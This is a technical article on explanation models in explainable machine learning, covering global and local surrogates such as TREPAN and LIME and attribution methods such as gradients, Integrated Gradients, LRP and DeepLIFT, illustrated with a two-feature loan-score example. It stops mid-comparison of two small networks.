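# Explanation models in explainable machine learning: surrogate and attribution approaches

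## What is an explanation model?

An explanation model is a simple model that people use to account for what a more complicated model, the *target model*, does. The target model usually comes from machine learning. A training program tunes it on a large set of past cases so that it can turn a new input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a sentence, into a score or a probability. Mathematically, the target model is a function, f, and the explanation model is a second function, g, which a person can read and which should agree with f on at least some inputs.

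People want a g when f is a *black box*. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. Deep neural networks are too complicated because one prediction can take millions of multiplications, which nobody can follow from input to output (Christoph Molnar, *Methods Overview*, in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, third edition, 2025). COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because its formula is a trade secret.

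### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

One way around the problem is to use a model that is *interpretable by design* instead of a black box. The learning algorithm then searches only among models that people can read, such as a linear formula with few terms, a shallow decision tree or a short list of if-then rules. Rudin recommends such models for high-stakes decisions and gives COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors, as an example. CORELS, an algorithm that looks for if-then patterns in data, produced three rules that predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS using only age and the number of past crimes.

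Researchers disagree about how often a simple, readable model can match a complex one. Rudin argues that the two often show no significant difference in performance on structured data with meaningful features, but *Improving Explanations* (2026), which reviews both camps, calls the trade-off between accuracy and explainability contentious. The choice of readable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets, and two dominated the regression tasks: explainable boosting machines, which roughly add up one learned curve per feature, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula.

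A *post hoc* method explains a model after training without changing it, so anyone who already has a black box must use one. Some post hoc methods need access to the internals of f, such as its gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. Others are *model-agnostic* and need only the outputs f gives for chosen inputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method called LIME and made the case for model-agnostic explanation. The same tool then works on any classifier, including future ones, and a practitioner choosing between two models can compare their explanations.

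The drawback is that a post hoc explanation is usually an estimate, even where an exact answer exists. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested two post hoc methods on a model that is interpretable by design, treating it as a black box. It compared each method's ranking of the features with their exact overall importance, which can be read directly from the model. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders. KernelSHAP, a sampling version of the attribution method SHAP, reached 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and only about six of its ten strongest features were among the true top ten. Some of LIME's shortfall may come from the test itself, since LIME explains single predictions and the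 test scored an overall ranking.

The two approaches are less distinct than their names suggest. A boosted ensemble of decision trees counts as a black box, but *Methods Overview* observes that limiting every tree to a single split turns the ensemble into something like a sum of one curve per feature, which people can plot and read.

### One prediction or the whole model

An explanation can cover all of f or a small part of it. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes explaining the *model* from explaining an *outcome*. Explaining the model is *global* and means finding a comprehensible predictor that mimics f across its inputs, such as a decision tree that stands in for a neural network. Explaining an outcome is *local* and means giving the reasons for f's output on one record.

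Early work, which extracted rules and trees from neural networks, mostly aimed at global explanations. LIME and many later methods give local ones instead, because a simple g cannot match a complex f everywhere but may approximate it well enough near a single point. A local explanation cannot replace a global one. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that matter a great deal overall may matter little in a particular case, and vice versa. For example, a bank's model might rely heavily on income for most applicants but hardly at all for one who went bankrupt last year.

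### Two definitions

The idea that an explanation is itself a model has two standard sources. In the first, Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation as a model g from a class G of potentially interpretable models, such as linear models, decision trees and falling rule lists (if-then rules in order of decreasing probability). A model in G can still be too complex to interpret, as a decision tree with ten thousand branches would be. They therefore add a measure of complexity, Ω(g), such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. They then look for a g with low Ω(g) that closely approximates f, the model being explained, around the case in question.

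A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced both SHAP and the term "explanation model" in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They note that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A deep network is too hard to understand to serve as its own explanation, so a simpler model is needed. They define an explanation model as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". This is looser than the LIME definition because it specifies no class G and has no term for complexity. It is also more ambitious, because they propose to treat every explanation of a prediction as a model, even when the method that produces it does not fit one. DeepLIFT, for instance, passes credit for a neural network's output back to its inputs without fitting a model. Lundberg and Lee's proposal makes SHAP and LIME look related, but not everyone accepts it.

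Both definitions depend on the words *interpretable* and *approximation*, which neither paper defines precisely. Whether a model is interpretable depends on the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that nobody can comprehend a linear model in which thousands of features contribute, even when every weight is shown, and that a small Bayesian network may suit an engineer but baffle a layperson. An approximation must hold over some range of inputs and within some tolerance. LIME sets the range by giving more weight to inputs near the case being explained, but neither definition sets a tolerance. Rudin argues that an approximation should not be called an explanation at all.

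### Simplified inputs and the way back

People cannot read most of the input to f. A text classifier may receive word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words, and an image classifier receives three colour values for every pixel. So g often takes a coarser *simplified input*, a string of ones and zeros in which each digit records whether one recognisable piece of the case is kept (1) or removed (0). In a sentence the pieces are words, so 11111 might stand for "the service was not bad" and 11101 for "the service was bad". In a photograph the pieces are *super-pixels*, patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. For tables, *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes the usual method, which divides each numerical column into ranges and assigns 1 to a value in the same range as that of the case and 0 to any other.

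But f cannot run on ones and zeros. Something has to turn each string back into a real input, and Lundberg and Lee write this step as a mapping, h_x. Call the case x and its all-ones string x′. Then h_x(x′) = x, because keeping everything returns the original. The subscript matters. The string 11101 means one thing for a sentence about service and another for a sentence about the weather, so h_x has to carry the original case along with it, which is how so short a string can stand for so much. A local explanation model then aims at

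g(z′) ≈ f(h_x(z′)) for strings z′ close to x′.

For word counts, h_x maps a 1 to the word's original count and a 0 to zero. For images, it maps a 1 to the super-pixel's original values and a 0 to an average of the neighbouring pixels.

That paint is an example of a replacement value, which every such method must choose because most models cannot take an input with a missing feature. The *baseline* is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, that supplies these values and against which the prediction is compared. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common baselines: all zeros, the population average, random draws from the training data, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of the photograph.

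The colour used to hide segments can greatly change the classifier's output. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that an image classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83 per cent, and hid every segment but one. When they painted each hidden segment in its own average colour, the probability was still 77 per cent. When they painted the segments black, it fell to 9 per cent. The string of ones and zeros recording which segments were hidden was the same both times. Patches of average colour leave the outlines between segments partly visible, which can be enough for the classifier to recognise the dog. So a 0 in the string may mark a segment as removed when some of its information is still in the image.

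The strings of ones and zeros have other limits. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of patches present or absent can explain that label, because the tone is in every patch. For tables, Sokol and Flach point out that if the piece is "70 g of sugar per 100 g", a product with no sugar and a product of pure sugar both get a 0, so the 0 does not determine which value to put back into f. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, raise a more formal objection. Because g takes ones and zeros and f takes continuous numbers, the two do not share a domain, so in their view g does not properly approximate f. Instead, g approximates f together with h_x, and changing h_x changes what g approximates.

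### How far the term stretches

Researchers disagree on what counts as an explanation model. According to Rudin, "explanation" most often refers to a second model built to reproduce most of a black box's behavior. A decision tree trained to copy a neural network fits this definition. Read strictly, the definition excludes a heat map laid over a photograph, because a heat map makes no predictions.

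Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) use the term "surrogate" more broadly in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than fifty earlier surveys. On their account, every post hoc method relies on a helper model that either mimics the target model fully or approximates only one aspect of it, such as how much each input feature contributed. The literature tends to reserve "surrogate" for full mimics, but Schwalbe and Finzel find the two kinds hard to tell apart in practice and call both surrogates. They call LIME a "corner case" because it produces both a weight for each feature and a small linear model that could be used on its own.

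The widest usage comes from philosophy of science. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, count SHAP values, heat maps and counterfactuals (changes to the input that would have altered the output) as models *of* the target model, in the sense that they represent it. They stress the "of" because readers who see both called "models" may take the explanation for a rival model of the world, when it represents only the target. Molnar's *Methods Overview* uses the term more narrowly. It describes SHAP and LIME as "a kind of 'model'" on top of the target, but leaves out counterfactuals because they report what the target actually outputs.

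Some authors don't call an explanation a model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines an explanation as whatever an explanation algorithm returns at a given point, and treats a SHAP explanation as just a list of numbers. Sarpong and Commey likewise define attribution as a vector that divides one prediction among the features. They treat it as one narrow task within explanation, which also includes rules, examples and counterfactuals.

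Terminology varies between sources. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses "explanation model" for a system that generates explanations. Engineers use "surrogate" for a fast approximation of a slow computer simulation, as in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), and this approximation is often a neural network that itself needs explaining. The ICO, the British data-protection regulator, covers surrogates under the heading "supplementary models" in its *Annexe 3*.

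A practical way to distinguish most explanations is to test them on a new input. Here, a *surrogate* is an explanation model fitted to the outputs of f. It returns a prediction for the new input, which can be checked against f's own prediction. An *attribution* is a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides a single prediction among the features. It appears to take no new input and predict nothing, so it needs a different kind of test. LIME produces both, since it fits a surrogate and then shows the user the surrogate's weights.

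### A loan score with two features

A very small target model is enough to show how the approaches differ. Suppose a bank scores applicants with

f(x1, x2) = x1 + 2·x1·x2,

where x1 and x2 are two facts about the applicant, say income and repayment record, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody needs help to read this formula, and that makes it useful, because a reader can hold any explanation of it against the truth. The applicant in question is at (1, 1), the top of both scales, and the baseline is (0, 0). Two features give four simplified inputs:

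| Features kept | Simplified input | Real input | Output of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 00 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 alone | 10 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x2 alone | 01 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| both | 11 | (1, 1) | 3 |

Here the mapping back to real inputs is trivial because each digit is the value of its feature. However, the strings represent only the four corners of a square. An applicant at (0.5, 0.5) scores 1, but no string represents them.

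The applicant at (1, 1) scores 3 points more than the baseline, and the table shows why those points are hard to divide between x1 and x2. Changing x1 alone adds 1 point and changing x2 alone adds nothing, so changing both would add only 1 point if the effects were additive. In any sum of the form c + a(x1) + b(x2), moving x1 from 0 to 1 adds the same amount whatever x2 is. In the loan score, that move adds 1 point when x2 is 0 and 3 points when x2 is 1, so no such sum can match all four outputs.

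This is called an *interaction*, which *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) defines as any non-additive effect of several features on an outcome. Molnar gives a more everyday example in *Feature Interaction*, another chapter of the textbook. A model values a small house in a bad location at 150,000. A good location adds 50,000 and a large house adds 100,000, but the model values a large house in a good location at 400,000, which is 100,000 more than the sum of these amounts. The extra 100,000 comes from size and location together. In the loan score, 2 of the 3 points come from x1 and x2 together, and a list with one number per feature has no entry for the pair.

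## How does a surrogate model explain a black box?

To build a surrogate, an analyst collects inputs, runs the target model f on them and trains a readable model g to reproduce the outputs. Because the labels come from f, a surrogate for a bank's loan model learns which applicants the model would approve, who may not be the ones who would repay.

A global surrogate trains on inputs from the whole range where people use the black box, while a local surrogate trains on variations of a single case.

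### TREPAN: a tree that copies a network

The classic global method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1996) introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) credits them with the first algorithm of this kind to use decision trees. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm has a fixed set of training cases. Every split divides them further, so the lowest splits are based on very few cases. TREPAN avoids this problem because it can generate new cases and label them with the network's predictions.

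It begins by running the network on the training examples and replacing their true labels with the network's answers. It then grows a tree from a single root, always expanding the node with the most room for improvement. The score for a node n is

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that 40 per cent of inputs reach, with 90 per cent agreement, scores 0.04. A node that only 10 per cent reach, with 50 per cent agreement, scores 0.05 and goes first.

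TREPAN chooses a split only once the node has a minimum number of cases, which was 1,000 in the experiments. If too few training examples reach the node, TREPAN generates more cases by drawing each feature at random from its distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path from the root. Because it draws each feature separately, some generated cases combine values that never occur together in reality. The split can be a single test or an *m-of-n* test, such as "at least two of these three: high income, no missed payments, owns a home". TREPAN starts from the best single test and adds conditions step by step. A node becomes a leaf once it is very likely that the network puts nearly all cases there in one class. The tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes.

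TREPAN was tested on four classification tasks and compared with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data. Fidelity here is the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network agree.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
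| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees trained to copy a network were more accurate than the trees trained directly on the data, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA, the TREPAN tree had an average of 10 internal nodes and the C4.5 tree had 155. They are less impressive as explanations, because on promoters the tree and the network disagreed on one test case in seven, and in those cases the tree explains a prediction that the network did not make.

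### Trees with a statistical guarantee

A fidelity score from a test set comes with no promise about other inputs. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, supply one by borrowing from learning theory. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the theorem gives a number of queries, m, that is large enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, any tree that makes no more than k mistakes on the m sampled inputs will disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs from the same distribution. The requirement is

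m ≥ (1/ε) · [ln(|H| · (k + 1) · ε^(1−k) / δ) + k] + k,

together with m ≥ k/ε. Here |H| is the number of trees under consideration. It appears because a bad tree can match a small sample by luck, and with more candidate trees there are more chances for one to be lucky. With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1, 22 yes-or-no features and trees of three internal nodes, the formula asks for 124 queries if the tree must match all of them and 277 if it may miss ten.

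The TREPAC algorithm draws its whole sample at the start. Generating extra cases at each node, as TREPAN does, would change the distribution, and the theorem would no longer apply.

Ozaki and colleagues tried TREPAC on four BERT-based language models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. Each sentence had the form "[blank] was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", with five possible periods, nine places and eight occupations. They recorded whether the model rated "she" or "he" as more likely. Occupation dominated the resulting trees. The rule that a nurse is "she" made up half of the rules they list as most frequent, followed by rules that industrialists, footballers and boxers are "he".

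This trial shows that the method runs, but the guarantee was unnecessary. The template yields only 360 sentences, so the researchers could have put all of them through each model and counted the disagreements exactly. A tolerance of 0.2 is also generous, since it allows the tree to be wrong about one sentence in five. The theorem is more useful when the inputs cannot all be listed, but its other condition is then harder to meet. It assumes that some tree in the class matches f perfectly. A tree may disagree with f on k sampled inputs and still qualify, but if f is complicated, there may be no small tree that qualifies.

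### LIME, line by line

LIME fits a new linear g for each case. Take a classifier that scores reviews as positive or negative, and the review "the service was not bad". Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the public LIME software does with a text like this:

1. It writes the review as the simplified input 11111, with one digit for each distinct word.
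2. It makes 5,000 altered copies. For each copy it picks how many words to delete, with every number from one to five equally likely, and then picks which words at random. If a word occurs several times, all its occurrences go.
3. It runs f on every copy and records the probability that f gives to the class in question.
4. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros, with the weights deciding how much each copy counts.
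6. It shows the user the words with the largest coefficients.

The weight in step 4 comes from a *kernel*, a function that falls as distance grows. Ribeiro and colleagues use

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance between the case x and the altered copy z, and σ is the *kernel width*. A small σ makes distant copies count for almost nothing, and a very large σ makes all copies count about equally. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau point out, the weight depends only on how many words are missing. At the software's default width, their formula gives a copy of the five-word review a weight of 0.91 with one word missing and 0.34 with three missing. Deleting "not" costs the same as deleting "the", although only one of these deletions reverses the meaning.

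Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole task as a single objective:

explanation of x = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

The first term is unfaithfulness, the weighted sum of squared gaps between the two models:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where z′ is the string of ones and zeros for the copy z. The second term is complexity. In their experiments Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more, so in effect it is a cap on the length of the explanation.

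Finding the best K words exactly would require comparing a huge number of combinations, so LIME uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. *Lasso* is a form of linear regression that adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, to the squared error. A high λ forces every coefficient to zero. As λ falls, words enter the model one at a time, roughly in order of how much of the remaining error they account for, and LIME keeps the first K. It then discards the Lasso coefficients, which the penalty has shrunk, and fits weighted least squares without the penalty to the chosen words.

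Running f takes nearly all the computing time. In 2016, processing 5,000 samples on a laptop took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for a large image network.

### A classifier that had learned the wrong words

Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known text example is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly. LIME explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

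The researchers confirmed the problem without LIME by running the classifier on 819 web pages they had collected on each subject, where its accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent. A second version, trained after they had removed many such words by hand, did worse on the held-out posts (88.6 per cent) but better on the web pages (69.0 per cent). Anyone who compared only the held-out scores would have picked the worse classifier. This is good evidence that a local surrogate can expose a gross fault, although this fault was easy for LIME to detect because it lay in single words whose presence pushed the prediction in one direction.

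The LIME paper describes another limitation besides the sepia photographs, which no list of image patches can explain. If f is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear g. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g fits the altered copies and showing that measurement to the user, or using it to choose between families of g. They do not say how many samples are enough.

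### The loan score under different weights

The loan score f(x1, x2) = x1 + 2·x1·x2 has only four simplified inputs, so it is possible to run LIME on it by hand without any sampling. The outputs are 0 for the string 00, 1 for 10, 0 for 01 and 3 for 11, the applicant in question. Suppose each removed feature multiplies a string's weight by a factor r between 0 and 1. The full input then has weight 1, the strings 10 and 01 have weight r, and 00 has weight r². Weighted least squares gives these fits:

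| r | Weights of 11, 10, 01, 00 | Linear fit g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.5 + 2·z1 + 1·z2 |
| 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 | −0.89 + 2.33·z1 + 1.33·z2 |
| close to 0 | nearly all on 11 | −2 + 3·z1 + 2·z2 |

All three rows are correct solutions to the same least-squares problem with different weights. In the first row, g is a global surrogate. It has the same coefficients as the best linear fit to f over all possible applicants, if applicants are spread evenly over the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). In the last row, g describes f only close to the full input. Its slopes are 3 and 2, the points lost by removing x1 and x2 from that input. This local fit makes g predict −2 for the string 00, where f gives 0.

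The differences all come from the interaction. In general, the slopes are 1 + 2/(1 + r) for x1 and 2/(1 + r) for x2. The 1 is x1's effect on its own, and 2/(1 + r) is the amount of the two shared points that g assigns to each feature. With equal weights, this amount is one point. As r approaches 0, it approaches two, because removing either feature from the full input removes the whole interaction.

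In the first row, x1 matters twice as much as x2, but in the last row it matters only one and a half times as much. A LIME explanation therefore depends on both f and the neighbourhood, so the coefficients alone are only part of it.

On real models even the sign can change. Mardaoui and Garreau explained one text prediction at a range of kernel widths. The word "came" counted against the predicted class at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose it. (Kernel SHAP, which fits a similar regression, takes its weights from a formula instead.)

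### What LIME converges to

With enough samples the randomness in LIME averages out, and the coefficients settle on fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out these values for the default version for tables. In that version, the ranges that turn a number into a one or a zero are four bins per feature, each holding a quarter of the data. To make an altered copy, LIME picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value from inside the bin. When the kernel is wide, the coefficient of a feature approaches

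p/(p − 1) × (average of f when the feature is in the case's bin − average of f over all copies),

where p is the number of bins. Since the other features roam over the whole data set in both averages, this is a much less local quantity than the name LIME suggests.

Some results of the analysis are reassuring. If f is linear, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the true one. A feature that f ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. The explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, so an analyst can understand LIME's output for a forest by studying its individual trees.

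Any two cases that share all their bins get the same LIME explanation, even if f gives them different outputs, and a small step across a bin boundary can change the explanation completely. The coefficients also depend on the number of bins. Suppose f is linear, a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the case has the value 1. With four bins, the case's bin has its centre at 2.5, and the other three centres average about −0.83. The LIME coefficient is the true coefficient times the difference, 3.33. With five bins, the case falls in the middle bin, whose centre is 0, and the other four centres also average 0, so the LIME coefficient is 0 however strongly f depends on the feature. In an experiment with ten features, Garreau and von Luxburg found that going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

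The kernel width can also reduce a relevant feature's coefficient to zero. An earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), analysed a simplified LIME that measures distance between the real inputs instead of the strings of digits. For the model f(x) = 10·x1 − 10·x2, a width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero. The default version avoids this fault because the width does not affect its coefficients when f is linear. But with a non-linear model of wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg again saw a coefficient change sign as the width varied.

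*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that if the black-box model is smooth, LIME's explanations, with enough samples, resemble the results of integrated gradients summed over each image patch. Integrated gradients is an attribution method that doesn't fit a surrogate.

These theorems give little indication of how quickly LIME converges. The sample size that Mardaoui and Garreau's proof requires for text contains the factor e^(10/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, this factor is e^160, which is more samples than anyone could draw. Whether 5,000 samples are enough has to be tested experimentally.

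### Same case, different explanation

Experiments suggest that the usual sample sizes are often too small to give stable explanations. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a forest of 500 trees on breast cancer data and ran LIME 100 times on one patient, with 1,000 samples and a limit of five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) compared explanations of text classifiers made with the default 5,000 samples to those made with other sample sizes. Similarity fell by 16 to 28.5 per cent on average, and by more for longer documents.

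The instability comes mainly from random sampling, since each run trains g on different data. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. For tables, LIME also draws a random value inside each bin when it turns digits back into a real input, which *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) identifies as a second source of instability. Lasso adds to the problem because, when two features are almost equally useful, a slight change in the sample decides which enters first, and only K features reach the user. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but no less arbitrary, because another seed would have given another list.

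Drawing more samples makes repeated explanations more consistent, but it requires more runs of f. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that the practical way to speed LIME up is to query f less often, which makes repeated explanations disagree more. Zhou and colleagues try to add samples only when they are needed. Each time Lasso is about to admit a feature, their method tests whether the leading candidate would probably beat the runner-up again in a fresh sample. If not, it estimates how many samples would be enough to distinguish the two and starts again with that many. The method needs a limit on the number of samples because no number would be enough to distinguish two equally important features.

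The kernel that weights LIME's samples also contributes to its instability. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that this weighting made LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *GLIME* (2023) reports that in experiments on images, LIME was more stable without the weights, especially at small kernel widths. LIME scatters its samples widely and then gives most of them almost no weight, so only a few have much effect on the explanation. GLIME instead draws its samples near the case being explained and gets stable explanations from 200 to 400 of them.

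More samples would make LIME stable, so that it returned the same coefficient for "came" every time, but the coefficient's sign would still depend on the width of the neighbourhood. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a 2025 survey of LIME variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues, still lists both stability and fidelity among the method's challenges.

### Surrogates that can bend

Better sampling cannot help where a linear function is unable to approximate the black box, so several methods keep LIME's procedure but replace the linear surrogate g. LORE and LIME-SUP fit trees, LIMEtree fits one tree that covers several classes at once, and others use quadratic functions or random forests.

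HF-LIME, a recent example from *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025), differs from LIME in two ways. First, it samples from a ball around the case, picking a random direction and then a random distance from a distribution that matches the kernel, so it needs no weights afterwards. This technique comes from LEMON, a 2023 method that still fits a linear g. Second, HF-LIME fits multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS). MARS is built from hinge functions, each of which is zero up to some value t and then rises in a straight line, or is the mirror image of this. A sum of hinges is a line with bends, and a product of two hinges on different features can represent an interaction.

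Shrestha and colleagues compared the three methods on five tabular datasets, with three kinds of target model and six kernel widths. They measured the root mean squared error between g and f on 50,000 fresh points around each case. HF-LIME's error was on average 32 per cent lower than LEMON's and 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's. LEMON's error was 47 per cent lower than LIME's, so most of HF-LIME's improvement over LIME came from the sampling and the rest from the bends. The test suits LEMON and HF-LIME, since its points come from the same kind of ball that both methods train on. For a neural network on breast cancer data at LIME's default width, however, HF-LIME's error was higher than LEMON's, at 0.287 compared with 0.228.

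An explanation must be interpretable as well as fit the black box closely. Shrestha and colleagues describe MARS as about as interpretable as a linear model, but they did not test this on readers. Their scoring method is also questionable. It treats each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and adds these up for each feature. A hinge that is zero at the case contributes nothing to g's output there, whatever its coefficient, so a feature could score highly without contributing to that output.

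A tree with two splits reproduces all four of the loan score's outputs in the table, which no linear g can do. The tree gives 0 if x1 is 0, 1 if only x1 is 1, and 3 if both x1 and x2 are 1. MARS with products of hinges could recover the formula x1 + 2·x1·x2 itself. That would be ideal for a target with two features, but a surrogate that kept every interaction among hundreds of features would be as hard to read as the black box.

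## How does an attribution method explain a prediction?

An attribution gives how much each feature of an input x contributed to the output f(x), compared with the output for a baseline x′. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that people also rely on a baseline when they assign blame. Someone who blames snow for a late train compares the journey with one on a day without snow.

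With the loan score f(x1, x2) = x1 + 2·x1·x2, the applicant at (1, 1) scores 3 points higher than the baseline at (0, 0). The common methods attribute either (3, 2) or (2, 1) to x1 and x2, depending on how they count the 2 points from the interaction term 2·x1·x2.

### Gradients

The gradient method uses the slope of f at x as the attribution:

φ_i = ∂f/∂x_i, evaluated at x,

where φ_i is the number for feature i. Deep-learning software computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, so this method is very cheap. In the loan score, the slope for x1 is 1 + 2·x2, which is 3 at (1, 1), and the slope for x2 is 2·x1, which is 2. These are rates, not points. If x1 fell by 0.01, the applicant would lose 0.03 points. The gradient suits someone who wants to know how a small change would affect the score.

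*Gradient times input* multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

φ_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

This method multiplies each slope by its feature value, as practitioners do with the coefficients of a linear model. At (1, 1) both values are 1, so the attributions are again (3, 2). In a linear model with no constant term, the products add up to the output, but in the loan score they add up to 5 although the output is 3, because each slope includes the whole interaction.

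Both methods fail where f is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. SmoothGrad, a popular variant, averages the slopes over noisy copies of the input. This makes heat maps less speckled, but Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is the gradient of a smoothed version of f rather than f.

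### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids the flat spot by collecting slopes all the way from the baseline to the input:

φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, all the features move together in a straight line. For the loan applicant, the point on the line is (α, α). The slope for x1 there is 1 + 2α, which averages 2 between α = 0 and α = 1. The slope for x2 is 2α, which averages 1. The attribution is therefore (2, 1), which adds up to 3. The total always equals f(x) − f(x′), because over each short stretch of the line, the change in f is the sum of each feature's slope times the distance that feature moved. The attribution explains where the points came from when both features rise from the baseline at the same pace.

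In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

φ_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k from 1 to m.

With m = 1 and a baseline of zero, this is gradient times input, and the loan applicant's attributions are (3, 2). With m = 20, they are (2.05, 1.05). Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to come within 5 per cent, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to roughly the right total and to add steps if not.

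The method found faults in two networks. One, which sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, had learned to treat the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In the other, a chemistry network, several atoms of one molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. The cause was the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

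### Passing credit back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT need only one backward pass, but they replace the slopes with rules of their own. LRP starts with the output f(x), which it calls relevance, and hands it down layer by layer. In the basic rule, neuron i in one layer receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j,

where z_ij is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to neuron j in the layer above. Each neuron thus passes its relevance down in proportion to what it received from below. If a neuron with relevance 1 received 3 from one input and −1 from another, it passes back 1.5 and −0.5. The division is unstable when the contributions nearly cancel, so a common variant adds a small constant to the denominator.

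DeepLIFT compares the network's run on x with its run on a reference input, the baseline x′, and records how much each neuron's activation changes between the two. Under its Rescale rule, a ReLU's *multiplier* is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT combines these multipliers with the weights from layer to layer, as the chain rule combines slopes, and multiplies the result for each feature by the change in that feature. The attributions then add up to f(x) − f(x′). In the levelled-off example, the input to the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, and its attribution is 1, the full change in the prediction. Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero.

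The drawback is that the answer depends on how someone built the network. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

A(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

B(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

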